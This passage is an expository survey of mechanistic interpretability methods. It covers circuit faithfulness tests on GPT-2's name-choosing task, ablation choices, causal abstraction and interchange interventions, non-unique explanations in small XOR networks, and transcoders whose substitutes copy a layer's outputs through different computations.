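To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues removed the heads outside it by *mean ablation*, which replaces each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three different names. The averages preserve the information that a name should come next, but not which name. If F(M) is the average logit difference of the full model M and F(C) is that of the circuit C, *faithfulness* requires

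$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

to be small. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference.

A circuit can pass this test and still omit part of the mechanism. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from GPT-2, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. *Completeness* therefore requires the circuit and the model to respond alike when both lose the same heads. For every subset K of the circuit,

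$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. There are too many subsets to try them all. The gaps were small for random subsets and for whole types of head, but a search for bad cases found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's normal logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete, and the subsets with large gaps mixed several types of head in ways that Wang and colleagues could not interpret.

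*Minimality* requires every head v to matter in some situation. For each v there should be a set K of other heads in the circuit for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. Every head passed, although for some the change was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

Faithfulness can improve when a circuit leaves out heads that the model uses. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers, had a logit difference within 0.1 of GPT-2's, although completeness tests revealed its omissions more easily. Removing only the two negative name movers from the full circuit raised its logit difference from 3.10 to 4.07, above GPT-2's 3.56.

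Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, make the general point with a normalised score:

$$\Phi = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset}$$

Here m is the model's performance on the original prompt, m_C is the circuit's, and m_∅ is the model's performance on a corrupted prompt that calls for a different answer. A score below 1 implies that the circuit lacks connections that help with the task, while a score above 1 suggests that it lacks some that work against the correct answer. Hanna and colleagues therefore choose connections by the size of their effect, whatever its direction.

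### A claim about steps and a score for outputs

Wang and colleagues make a claim about what the heads do, but their faithfulness score compares only the final logit differences. Because the test removes parts of GPT-2, it supports one model-based claim, that these heads are nearly enough to choose the name when the other heads' outputs are held at their averages. It does not identify the algorithm the heads carry out. The rules "output the name that appears once" and "output the name that was not mentioned last" give the same answer for every sentence in the templates, so a circuit that followed one rule could get the same score as a circuit that followed the other.

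Other experiments in the paper do test the steps, including swapping the S-inhibition heads' outputs. To check whether the name movers copy names, another experiment calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five most likely output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues also patched the duplicate token and induction heads. Changing the position information in these heads' outputs had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing the name but not its position had less than 8%.

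These experiments support some parts of the account more strongly than others. Wang and colleagues did not work out from the weights how the duplicate token heads detect a repeated name, or why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. They also left the feed-forward networks out of their analysis, although removing all those after the first layer made GPT-2 give the wrong name a higher probability than the right one.

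### Sentences that break the algorithm

If a text mentions both names twice, discarding the repeated names leaves no answer. Wang and colleagues therefore predicted that GPT-2 would do worse on such texts. As predicted, when they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one, GPT-2 preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra mention of "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%. But with the extra "Mary", GPT-2 still preferred "Mary" more than three quarters of the time, and the three-step algorithm doesn't explain how.

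In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit itself on such sentences. The table gives average logit differences over 200 prompts of each kind.

| Mentions of "Mary" in the prompt | GPT-2 | Circuit | Circuit ÷ GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| 2 | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| 3 | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

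The circuit did much better than the model it was supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. In the original sentences, only the second "John" had an important route through the duplicate token and induction heads to the output, so the circuit includes that route and the test replaces the others with averages. When "Mary" is also repeated, the ablation removes that information. The S-inhibition heads then receive a signal only about "John", which is always the wrong answer. In the full model, one of these heads divides its attention between the second "John" and the second "Mary".

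The circuit therefore succeeds on these sentences because of how the test works, and GPT-2 does not solve them this way. A score above 1 does not necessarily mean that the circuit is missing components with negative effects.

### How the method of ablation changes the score

Wang and colleagues' 87% also depends on the choices they made when testing the original sentences. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test with other reasonable choices and got scores from below 0%, meaning a preference for the wrong name, to above 100%.

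| Choice | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Remove connections between components instead of whole heads | Higher |
| Replace activations with those from one other prompt instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate at every position in the sentence instead of only those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more prompts when calculating replacement values | Higher |
| Test sentences that begin "When John and Mary" instead of "When Mary and John" | Higher |

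Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections at particular positions, so a test that removes the other connections at those positions matches their claim best. In that test the median score was well over 100%.

The score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose GPT-2's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Averaging the logit differences first, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 3.5/4.1, or 85%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75% + 500%)/2, or about 288%. On the real data, the second method also gave substantially higher scores. Scores for individual prompts varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent.

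Miller and colleagues found that seven earlier studies had each used a different combination of choices. They argue that the choice of ablation partly determines which circuit is correct, so the problem isn't only one of measurement. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program instead of trained. At each position, it calculates the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections supplies only information about positions, which is the same for every input. Replacing that connection's activation with one from another input therefore changes nothing, and under this ablation the circuit doesn't need the connection. It does need the connection if the activation is replaced with zeros, because that destroys the information about positions.

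Three automatic methods for finding circuits recovered this model's circuit perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit with the same kind of ablation the methods used. Before that, the methods had seemed to make mistakes. In GPT-2, ablating with zeros tests whether a circuit can both predict that a name comes next and choose the name, while ablating with averages tests only the choice. A claim that a set of heads "does the task" is therefore incomplete without a description of what replaces the rest of the network.

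### Variance between prompts and circuits

Newer methods find circuits automatically by scoring every connection and keeping those with the largest scores. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) studied three ways the results vary.

A method can find different circuits when given different samples of prompts from the same templates. Wu and colleagues reduced this variation by changing how a widely used method, EAP-IG, scores connections. EAP-IG applies the idea behind Integrated Gradients to activations inside the network. It multiplies an activation's total change by the average gradient along the path between two prompts, even if most of the change happens on one part of the path. In one example, a branch that changes the output by 2/3 therefore gets a higher score than a branch that changes it by 1. Their version weights each gradient by how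 much the activation changes at that point. The circuits it found overlapped between samples at least as much as those found by EAP-IG, and often more.

Rewording the prompts changes which circuit is found, and better scoring does not remove this variation. On a subject-verb agreement task, GPT-2 small's circuits for different templates fell into two groups with almost no connections in common. On the prompt "The teachers the parent", the full model gave the correct verb forms 0.12 more probability than the wrong ones, but a circuit found on "The senators like to watch television shows and" gave them 0.22 less.

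Templates also affected the circuits for choosing a name. Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase the task in endless ways. Nainani and colleagues had found less variation. The new circuits they found for their altered sentences used all the original heads and shared 85 to 92% of their connections with the original circuit. But their sentences only added mentions of "Mary" to a familiar format.

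Third, a circuit's faithfulness varies from one prompt to the next. Wu and colleagues measure the error as |1 − Φ|. On one prompt, the error was 0.267 for a circuit with 31 connections and rose to around 80 when they added more connections. They consider such extreme values mostly harmless, because the denominator of Φ is often close to zero. If the model's output changes by only 0.001 between the corrupted and original prompts and the circuit's changes by 0.02, the error is 19, although the outputs differ by only 0.019. This is a reason to average before dividing, as Wang and colleagues did.

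The low value at 31 connections may also have been a coincidence. A circuit can match a model on one input while computing a different function, just as program C, 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), matches max(a, b) at (1, 1) but not at (0.5, 0.5). The program max(a, b) + 0.05 is off by 0.05 on every input, so it is worse than C at (1, 1), where C is exact. But it is better on average over all inputs between 0 and 1, because C's average error is about 0.083. Similarly, adding connections can bring a circuit closer to the model's function overall while making it worse on the one prompt that a researcher tests.

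Testing many prompts makes such coincidences less likely, but the test still compares functions, and Wu and colleagues call it a "crude surrogate" for comparing algorithms. They regard completeness as the closest available test of the algorithm, but testing it fully takes too much computation.

### Readable circuits in sparse models

GPT-2's circuits are hard to understand partly because each component takes part in many tasks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero, then pruned them to find the smallest circuit for each of several simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with a similar overall loss. Removing a circuit's nodes from the full model severely damaged the model's performance, so the nodes were necessary as well as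 sufficient.

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work on small two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits, and these looked interpretable. But Drori found four kinds of evidence that they did not describe what the models were doing:

- **A nonsense task.** Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that completed "when leo went to the woods," with "is" and the same sentence about Rita with "when", at over 95% accuracy. Choosing "he" or "she" correctly took about 10 nodes.
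- **Missing attention.** In one full model, a head attended strongly to the name when choosing a pronoun. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every word and worked only because the remaining value nodes responded almost exclusively to names.
- **Changed roles.** One node detected questions in the pruned circuit, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence did not indicate whether the sentence was a question.
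- **Different behaviour on new prompts.** In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first name. Drori pruned one model using only sentences whose two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. The full model was right for 81% of sentences with two names of the same gender. Yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that almost always failed on them.

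Gao and colleagues' test of necessity does not rule out such changes in role, because removing a node can damage the full model even if the node does something different in the circuit. A node or weight can also have several roles in the full model. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), which includes Drori's models in its tests, notes that one weight can contribute differently to many circuits.

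Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. One possible cause is layer normalisation, which rescales activations. Pruning makes the activations smaller, so the final normalisation enlarges what remains and turns a weak contribution to the right answer into a strong one. Fixing the scale at its value in the full model led to much larger circuits, and improved results on same-gender sentences for one model but worsened them for another.

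Drori also replaced removed activations with zeros, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Drori chose zeros because they gave smaller circuits, and later acknowledged that averages might have given more faithful ones. One commenter was surprised that zeros gave smaller circuits and reported generally finding the opposite in their own experiments, but called the evidence of changed roles "very crisp". Another objected that a search through enough random parts will always find something useful, as in the "lottery ticket" hypothesis about small subnetworks that learn well. Drori answered that those subnetworks are trained, while earlier work had found that pruning alone could make a network with random weights perform well.

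Sparsity doesn't seem to solve the problem of rewording either. Wu and colleagues tested Gao and colleagues' models on closing quotation marks in computer code. Circuits for different templates shared 31% of their connections in a sparse model and 37% in an ordinary model with a similar loss.

One commenter, who had seen similar failures in other work, suggested a stricter test in which an optimiser chooses which nodes outside the circuit to remove to do the most damage. A faithful circuit should keep working whichever of these nodes are removed. If two of them add 5 and −5 to the correct answer's logit, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so the circuit looks faithful, but removing only one shows that both matter. The optimiser needs some limits, such as using the same choice for a whole batch of prompts, because otherwise it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random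 noise.

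## Small networks whose every possible explanation can be listed

In a network with only a few units, researchers can test every candidate explanation and count how many pass, whereas GPT-2 has too many possible circuits to test them all. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) did this with very small networks trained to compute Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. One was XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

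Programs A and B showed that two systems can behave the same way but work differently. Méloux and colleagues instead studied whether the usual tests pick out only one explanation of a single network.

### Starting from the circuit or from the algorithm

Researchers look for mechanisms in two ways. In the *where-then-what* approach, they find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its parts do, as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-2. In the *what-then-where* approach, they start with a possible algorithm and search the network for activations that behave like the algorithm's intermediate values.

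Using the first strategy, Méloux and colleagues searched through the possible circuits in a network and found 85 that computed XOR correctly on all four inputs. They then listed the ways to interpret each circuit as a set of logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

One circuit can have several interpretations. Suppose one hidden unit is active only when a is 1 and b is 0, another is active only when b is 1 and a is 0, and the output is 1 if either is active. If "active" means true, the units compute "a and not b" and "b and not a", and the output is true if either is true. If "active" means false, they compute "if a then b" and "if b then a", and the output is true unless both are true. The researcher can choose the meaning separately for each hidden unit, which gives four interpretations.

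These four differ only in their labels, but some alternatives differ more. For example, a network might contain two separate routes that each compute XOR, and a circuit made from either route alone would have perfect accuracy.

Larger networks had more explanations, partly because they have many more possible circuits. A network with two inputs, one output and two hidden layers of two units has 10 connections, which gives 1,024 ways to choose which to keep. With three units in each hidden layer, it has 18 connections and 262,144 ways. Training a network on more functions at once reduced the number of explanations.

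### Swapping activations between two inputs

Getting four outputs right is a weak requirement, so tests inside the network might be expected to eliminate most of these explanations. The standard test is the *interchange intervention*, which pairs activation patching with a matching swap in a proposed algorithm. The researcher patches activations from one input, the source, into a run on another, the base, makes the same swap in the algorithm, and checks whether the two give the same answer. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the proportion of swaps on which they agree:

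$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(x,x')\in P}\mathbf{1}\Big[N\big(x;\,h\leftarrow h(x')\big) = A\big(x;\,V\leftarrow V(x')\big)\Big]$$

Here P is the set of pairs of a base x and a source x′, N is the network, h the chosen activations, A the algorithm, and V the variable that h supposedly represents.

Consider a network that computes XOR with three hidden values:

$$v = \max(0,\,a+b-1),\qquad p = \max(0,\,a-v),\qquad q = \max(0,\,b-v)$$

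The first hidden layer contains v and copies of a and b, and the second contains p and q. The output is 1 if p + q is above 0.5. Three algorithms give the right answer on all four inputs:

- **Veto.** Check whether both inputs are 1. Return 1 if at least one input is 1, unless both are.
- **Mismatch.** Check whether both inputs are 1, and whether at least one is. Return 1 if the two checks disagree.
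- **Two cases.** Check for a without b, and for b without a. Return 1 if either check succeeds.

The first two algorithms check whether both inputs are 1, and v is the natural place to look for the result. The table shows three of the 16 possible swaps of v.

| Base | Source | Change in v | Network's output | Veto | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
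| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, v indicates that both inputs are 1 when neither is. Mismatch predicts an output of 1, but the network returns 0, so this swap refutes Mismatch, which no input-output test could do. It is the only swap on which Mismatch fails, so Mismatch's IIA is 15/16, or 94%, while Veto's is 100%.

But the Two cases algorithm, with p and q as its variables, also has an IIA of 100%. If a swap changes p to p′, the network returns 1 when p′ or q is 1, as the algorithm predicts. So two different algorithms pass the same internal test on the same network.

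They do not contradict each other here, because a fuller description would include v, p and q. But a researcher who stopped at the first algorithm to score 100% would not know that anything was missing.

In a trained network, Méloux and colleagues found 159 mappings between the variables of two candidate algorithms and the network that had perfect IIA and were minimal, meaning they included nothing unnecessary. More than one algorithm could fit the network, and the same algorithm could fit it in more than one place, so the explanations are not unique even when the tests intervene inside the network.

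### Causal abstraction

The theory behind interchange interventions is *causal abstraction*. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the network have the same effects as the matching interventions on the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write this as

$$\tau\big(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)\big) = \text{Run}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

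where 𝓛 is the network, 𝓗 is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. The map τ translates activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates the intervention. In the XOR example, τ reads v as the answer to "are both inputs 1?", and ω translates "set v to 1" as "set that answer to yes".

In the simplest version, each variable corresponds to its own group of neurons. Trained networks often spread information over many neurons, so researchers usually allow an invertible map to transform a layer's activations first. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that is given two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs match or neither does. Researchers could not find the expected algorithm in groups of neurons, but they found it after rotating a layer's activation space.

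### Trying to single out one subcircuit

*Which Circuit Is It?*, a 2026 blog series by the pseudonymous writer unruly abstractions, tested whether further evidence could distinguish between the circuits in a tiny XOR network with two hidden layers of two units each. Several of the network's subcircuits computed XOR perfectly. Choosing the simplest did not identify a single one, because some had the same number of connections arranged differently.

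The first tests measured *observational faithfulness*, which is behavioural faithfulness (matching outputs) over a stated range of inputs. Adding random noise to the inputs made all the subcircuits disagree with the network at times, but neither noise nor unfamiliar inputs such as (0, 10) clearly separated the two best subcircuits, numbered 34 and 44.

The blogger had trained this network on noisy inputs. A second network, trained almost without noise, showed larger differences between subcircuits, but none was consistently best. Subcircuit 44 did better than subcircuit 47 under noise but worse on unfamiliar inputs. Some subcircuits even computed XOR more accurately than the full network under noise, but this is not evidence that they describe the network well.

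*Poking and Editing the Circuits*, the next entry, changed activations in the first network. When the new values were within the normal range, subcircuit 34 predicted the effects on the full network slightly better than subcircuit 44 did. Extreme values inside the subcircuits were uninformative, probably because the units' outputs level off. For every candidate subcircuit, extreme values in the units outside it changed the network's answer, although those units were supposed to be irrelevant. So no candidate fully explained the network under such interventions.

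*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* then exchanged activations between runs on different inputs. Several subcircuits scored perfectly on tests of whether the units inside them were sufficient and necessary for the answer. Tests of the units outside the subcircuits separated the candidates, and subcircuit 34 had the highest scores.

This improves on comparing outputs and shows that better internal tests can reduce the number of explanations. But "subcircuit 34" specifies only which units to keep. Several versions with different connections between those units had identical scores, so the scores did not determine how the units work together.

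### When the map does the computation

A flexible enough map can make almost any algorithm fit. Geiger and colleagues give an example based on the task with two pairs of objects. The expected algorithm has three steps:

1. Set b₁ to 1 if the first pair matches.
2. Set b₂ to 1 if the second pair matches.
3. Return 1 if b₁ equals b₂.

Another circuit stores d₁, which is 1 if the first pair matches, and d₂, which is already the final answer. It outputs d₂ and doesn't use d₁. Someone can still "find" the expected algorithm in this circuit by taking b₁ to be d₁, and b₂ to be 1 whenever d₁ equals d₂.

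Suppose only the first pair matches, so d₁ is 1 and d₂ is 0. The map gives b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0. An interchange intervention changes b₁ to 0, and translating back gives d₁ = 0 and d₂ = 1. The circuit then outputs 1, as the algorithm predicts for two pairs that both don't match. The output agrees with the algorithm's prediction for every swap, so IIA is 100%. But the comparison takes place in the map, which changes the stored answer, d₂, whenever b₁ changes. Changing d₁ alone would not affect the output.

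Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a general version of this. If the maps can be any invertible functions, then any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, provided that:

- the possible inputs can be listed (they are countable), as all finite texts can;
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input;
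- every possible output can be produced from each layer by some choice of activations;
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer;
- the network gives the correct answer for every input.

The theorem covers interventions whose values come from running the network or algorithm on other inputs. Those runs can themselves include earlier interventions of the same kind.

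The proof builds the maps one layer at a time. Every input produces distinct activations, so a map can compute from them the values that the algorithm's variables should have. It stores those values in some units and the remaining information in the others. After a swap, the map can produce activations that make the rest of the network output the algorithm's answer, because the third condition guarantees that such activations exist. The map can in effect be a huge lookup table, and Sutter and colleagues compare it to extreme overfitting.

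They also tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. On the task with two pairs, they compared no map, a linear map, and a non-linear map (an invertible neural network) in a small trained network. With linear maps, IIA for the expected algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, which would normally suggest that its variables were harder to find there. With non-linear maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex maps still reached over 80% IIA in an untrained network with random weights.

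For the name-choosing task, Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and an algorithm with one intermediate variable, which records whether the names in a sentence follow the order A, B, A or A, B, B. The algorithm uses this order to choose the missing name. Non-linear maps gave perfect IIA for untrained models of every size. The 31- and 70-million-parameter models never learned the task, but the maps could still align the algorithm with them after full training, though less accurately than before.

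These models do not solve the task, so the theorem does not cover them. The experiments show that IIA can be high even when the theorem's conditions are not met. The network's behaviour alone would make it false to claim that a random network chooses names by this algorithm.

IIA was low when the test sentences used names absent from the maps' training data, so the maps had learned something specific to the names they were trained on. On the task with two pairs, IIA stayed at about 50% with all three kinds of map for an algorithm that begins by copying the first object. The theorem shows that a perfect map can exist, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small in this case.

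### Interventions that wake a dormant pathway

Even a linear intervention can have the expected effect for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) describes an "interpretability illusion" in which changing activations along a direction alters the output through a parallel pathway instead of through the feature the researcher is studying.

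Suppose a network receives a number x and stores it in two units, c and e. A third unit, d, is 0 for every ordinary input. The output is 2d + e, so c never affects the output, and d doesn't affect it for ordinary inputs. A researcher proposes that the sum c + d carries x to the output, and tests this by changing c and d together until their sum matches its value for another input.

| | c | d | e | Output |
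|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source, x = −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Base after the swap | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

In ordinary use, the output depends on x only through e. The swap still turns the base's output into the source's, which makes c + d appear to carry x. This happens because the swap takes information about x from c, which the network ignores, and uses it to change the output through d, which is normally dormant.

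Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024. According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu and colleagues argued that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the interventions, and that whether something counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. Geiger had also co-written the warning.

Part of the dispute is about which model-based claim the intervention is supposed to support. Moving c and d together does control the output, which could be useful to someone who wants to steer the network, but it is false that the network normally uses c + d to pass on x. The swap cannot show that this second claim is false, but other experiments can. Recording d on ordinary inputs would show that it never changes, and setting c alone to a new value would show that c has no effect on the output by itself.

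### Which maps to allow

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's conclusion as a minimal account of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. If a map exists, however complicated, someone who knows it can control the network by thinking in the algorithm's terms. They compare the result to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that simple definitions of implementation let almost any physical system count as running any computation.

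Geiger and colleagues do not think every implementation is a good explanation, because people usually want to predict what a system will do in new situations or after further training. Suppose a child who is shown two pairs of shapes or faces can tell whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. If we say the child judges whether each pair matches and then compares the two judgements, we expect the child to succeed with arrows too. An explanation of a network should also extend to new inputs. They think this is more likely if the map uses representations that the network relies on, and they see this as a partial justification for linear maps. They cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task, such as a question about prices in a different currency.

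The Pythia experiments offer some support for preferring linear maps. For the largest model, IIA with linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's own accuracy, while the most complex maps scored almost perfectly throughout. Sutter and colleagues say this makes linear maps intuitively appealing, but they cannot justify the preference formally. Linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's accuracy, so they may also have learned part of the task. Some small recurrent networks store sequences in ways that no linear map can separate, so a rule allowing only linear maps would miss real mechanisms.

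Limiting the maps also cannot guarantee a unique explanation. In the XOR example, the explanations Veto and Two cases both fit perfectly even when the activations are not rearranged.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could use stricter criteria based on causal abstraction, or require an explanation to pass several kinds of test. One such rule might require an explanation to account for every unit that affects the output. It would reject Veto, which leaves out p and q, and Two cases, which leaves out v, in favour of a description that includes all three. The results for subcircuit 34 also suggest that testing the units an explanation leaves out is especially informative. However, a description of everything that affects a large model's output might be too long for anyone to understand.

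A more pragmatic response is to stop requiring a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues note that prediction and control may not need one. In the XOR network, setting v to 1 always makes the output 0, and setting p to 1 always makes it 1. Someone can use either fact to control the network without deciding which algorithm describes it better. But they accept that having many explanations is a problem if the goal is to understand how the network reached its answer.

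It is also unclear how far results from tiny networks apply to language models. XOR has only four inputs, while a language model handles a huge variety of texts, which may rule out many explanations. Méloux and colleagues' two trends lead to opposite predictions for language models, which are much larger than the XOR networks but also learn far more tasks. Nobody can list every explanation of a language model to see which trend matters more.

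*Which Circuit Is It?* argues that a method that fails in the easiest possible setting, where the researcher knows the right answer, should not be trusted in harder ones. This is a good reason not to treat a perfect score as proof that an explanation is the only one, although it does not show how many rival explanations there are for a large model.

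## Transcoders that copy a layer's output by a different computation

To make a language model easier to understand, researchers often build a simpler model that imitates it. Their main tool is the transcoder, a sparse substitute for one of the original model's feed-forward layers. They train the transcoder to reproduce the layer's output, but it may compute that output through steps the layer doesn't use.

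### A readable substitute for a layer

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replaced a feed-forward layer with a much wider one in which, as in a sparse autoencoder, only a few features are active at a time. If x is the layer's input, the feature activations z and the transcoder's output TC are

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{dec}\,z(x) + b_{dec}$$

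where ReLU(u) = max(0, u) turns negative numbers into zero. Training minimises

$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda\,\|z(x)\|_1$$

Here MLP is the original layer. The first term rewards output that matches the layer's, and the second keeps most features inactive by penalising the sum of their activations. Dunefsky and colleagues call the first term the "faithfulness loss", but it compares only outputs.

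Olah (2025) points out in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that moving from sparse autoencoders to transcoders was a bigger change than researchers realised. An autoencoder's features describe what an activation vector contains, whereas a transcoder's describe how a layer turns one vector into another. The transcoder's description can be wrong even if every feature is easy to understand and the output is accurate.

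Similar features often appear in many consecutive layers, which makes circuits long. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, shortened them with a *cross-layer transcoder*, whose features each read the network's state at one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

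Here ŷ is the reconstructed output of feed-forward layer ℓ, and a holds the activations of the features that read from layer ℓ′. All the layers train together. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary per-layer transcoders showed a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to features in layer 1.

### Replacement models and attribution graphs

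Replacing all of a model's feed-forward layers with transcoders gives a *replacement model*. Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features for an 18-layer language model. On test prompts, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's only half the time.

To explain a single prompt, researchers build a *local replacement model*. It adds an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original layer's, and holds the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their original values. If the layer outputs 5 and the transcoder outputs 3, the error term is 2 and the total is correct. If a different prompt makes the layer output 7 and the transcoder 4, the error term is still 2, so the local replacement model gives 6 instead of 7. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the two models behave identically only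 on the given input. Even a local replacement model built from a transcoder with random weights would match the original exactly on that input, because the error terms would correct all the transcoder's mistakes.

An *attribution graph* is a diagram of the local replacement model at work on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely output tokens. An arrow from feature s to feature t has the strength

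$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where a is the activation of s and w is the weight of the connection. With the attention patterns and scales fixed, the arrows into a feature add up exactly to its input. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph shows features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activating features that promote their first letters.

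These sums are exact, but only for the replacement model. "The 'Digital' feature activates a 'say D' feature" is a model-based claim about the replacement, and it applies to the original only if the original works the same way. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by suppressing features in the original model. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. They also made the same changes to the activations of both models. The effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

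Ameisen and colleagues point out that direct arrows are almost certain to pass these tests. To suppress a feature, the experimenter changes the original model's activations along the feature's output vector, and the direct effect on a second feature follows from the same fixed weights used to calculate the arrow's strength. The informative tests measure indirect effects, which depend on how the original model's own layers respond to the change.

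### A memorised data point

Olah's example shows how a transcoder can go wrong within a single layer. The original layer takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

For −0.4, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.4. In the training data, each number was either 0 or a random value between −1 and 1. The transcoder learned almost exactly the same method as the original, with one feature for the positive part of each number and one for the negative part.

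Olah then repeated one data point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), until it made up 5% of the data. The transcoder developed a new feature, which adds the following to the output:

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(w\, p\cdot x - b)$$

The product p · x is the sum of the first three inputs. Suppose, for illustration, that w is 1 and b is 2. At p the sum is 3, so the feature's activation is 1 and it writes 1 to each of the first three outputs. This output is correct and needs only one active feature instead of three, which lowers the sparsity penalty. The ordinary features for those three inputs shifted so that they no longer activated at p. The original layer has no such feature and treats p like any other input.

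If the first input falls from 1 to 0.9, the original layer returns 0.9, 1 and 1. The memorising feature responds only to the sum of the inputs, so it returns 0.9 for all three outputs. The transcoder therefore matches the layer at p but not at this nearby input. In this case, a tester could find the problem from inputs and outputs alone by trying inputs close to p.

The memorising feature appeared only when the data contained a repeated point and training penalised active features. Such a feature can be correct. Language models probably memorise some texts, and their transcoders should have features that reflect this.

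### Matching the Jacobian

Olah's proposed remedy uses the *Jacobian*, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the first three numbers at p, the Jacobians of the original layer and the memorising feature are

$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

In the original, each output depends only on its own input. In the transcoder, each depends on all three. The remedy adds a penalty for the squared differences between the two tables:

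$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2$$

In this example the penalty is 6, one for each wrong entry. Computing full Jacobians for a large layer would take a great deal of computation, so Olah multiplies both Jacobians by random vectors and compares the results, which gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant factor. With this penalty, the memorising feature disappeared, but the features for the three repeated numbers were still slightly distorted.

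Olah gives a reason to expect this to work. The Jacobian of a ReLU layer is a sum with one term for each active unit, and each term combines the unit's input and output weights. The Jacobian therefore reflects the weights but ignores differences that don't matter, such as the order of the units.

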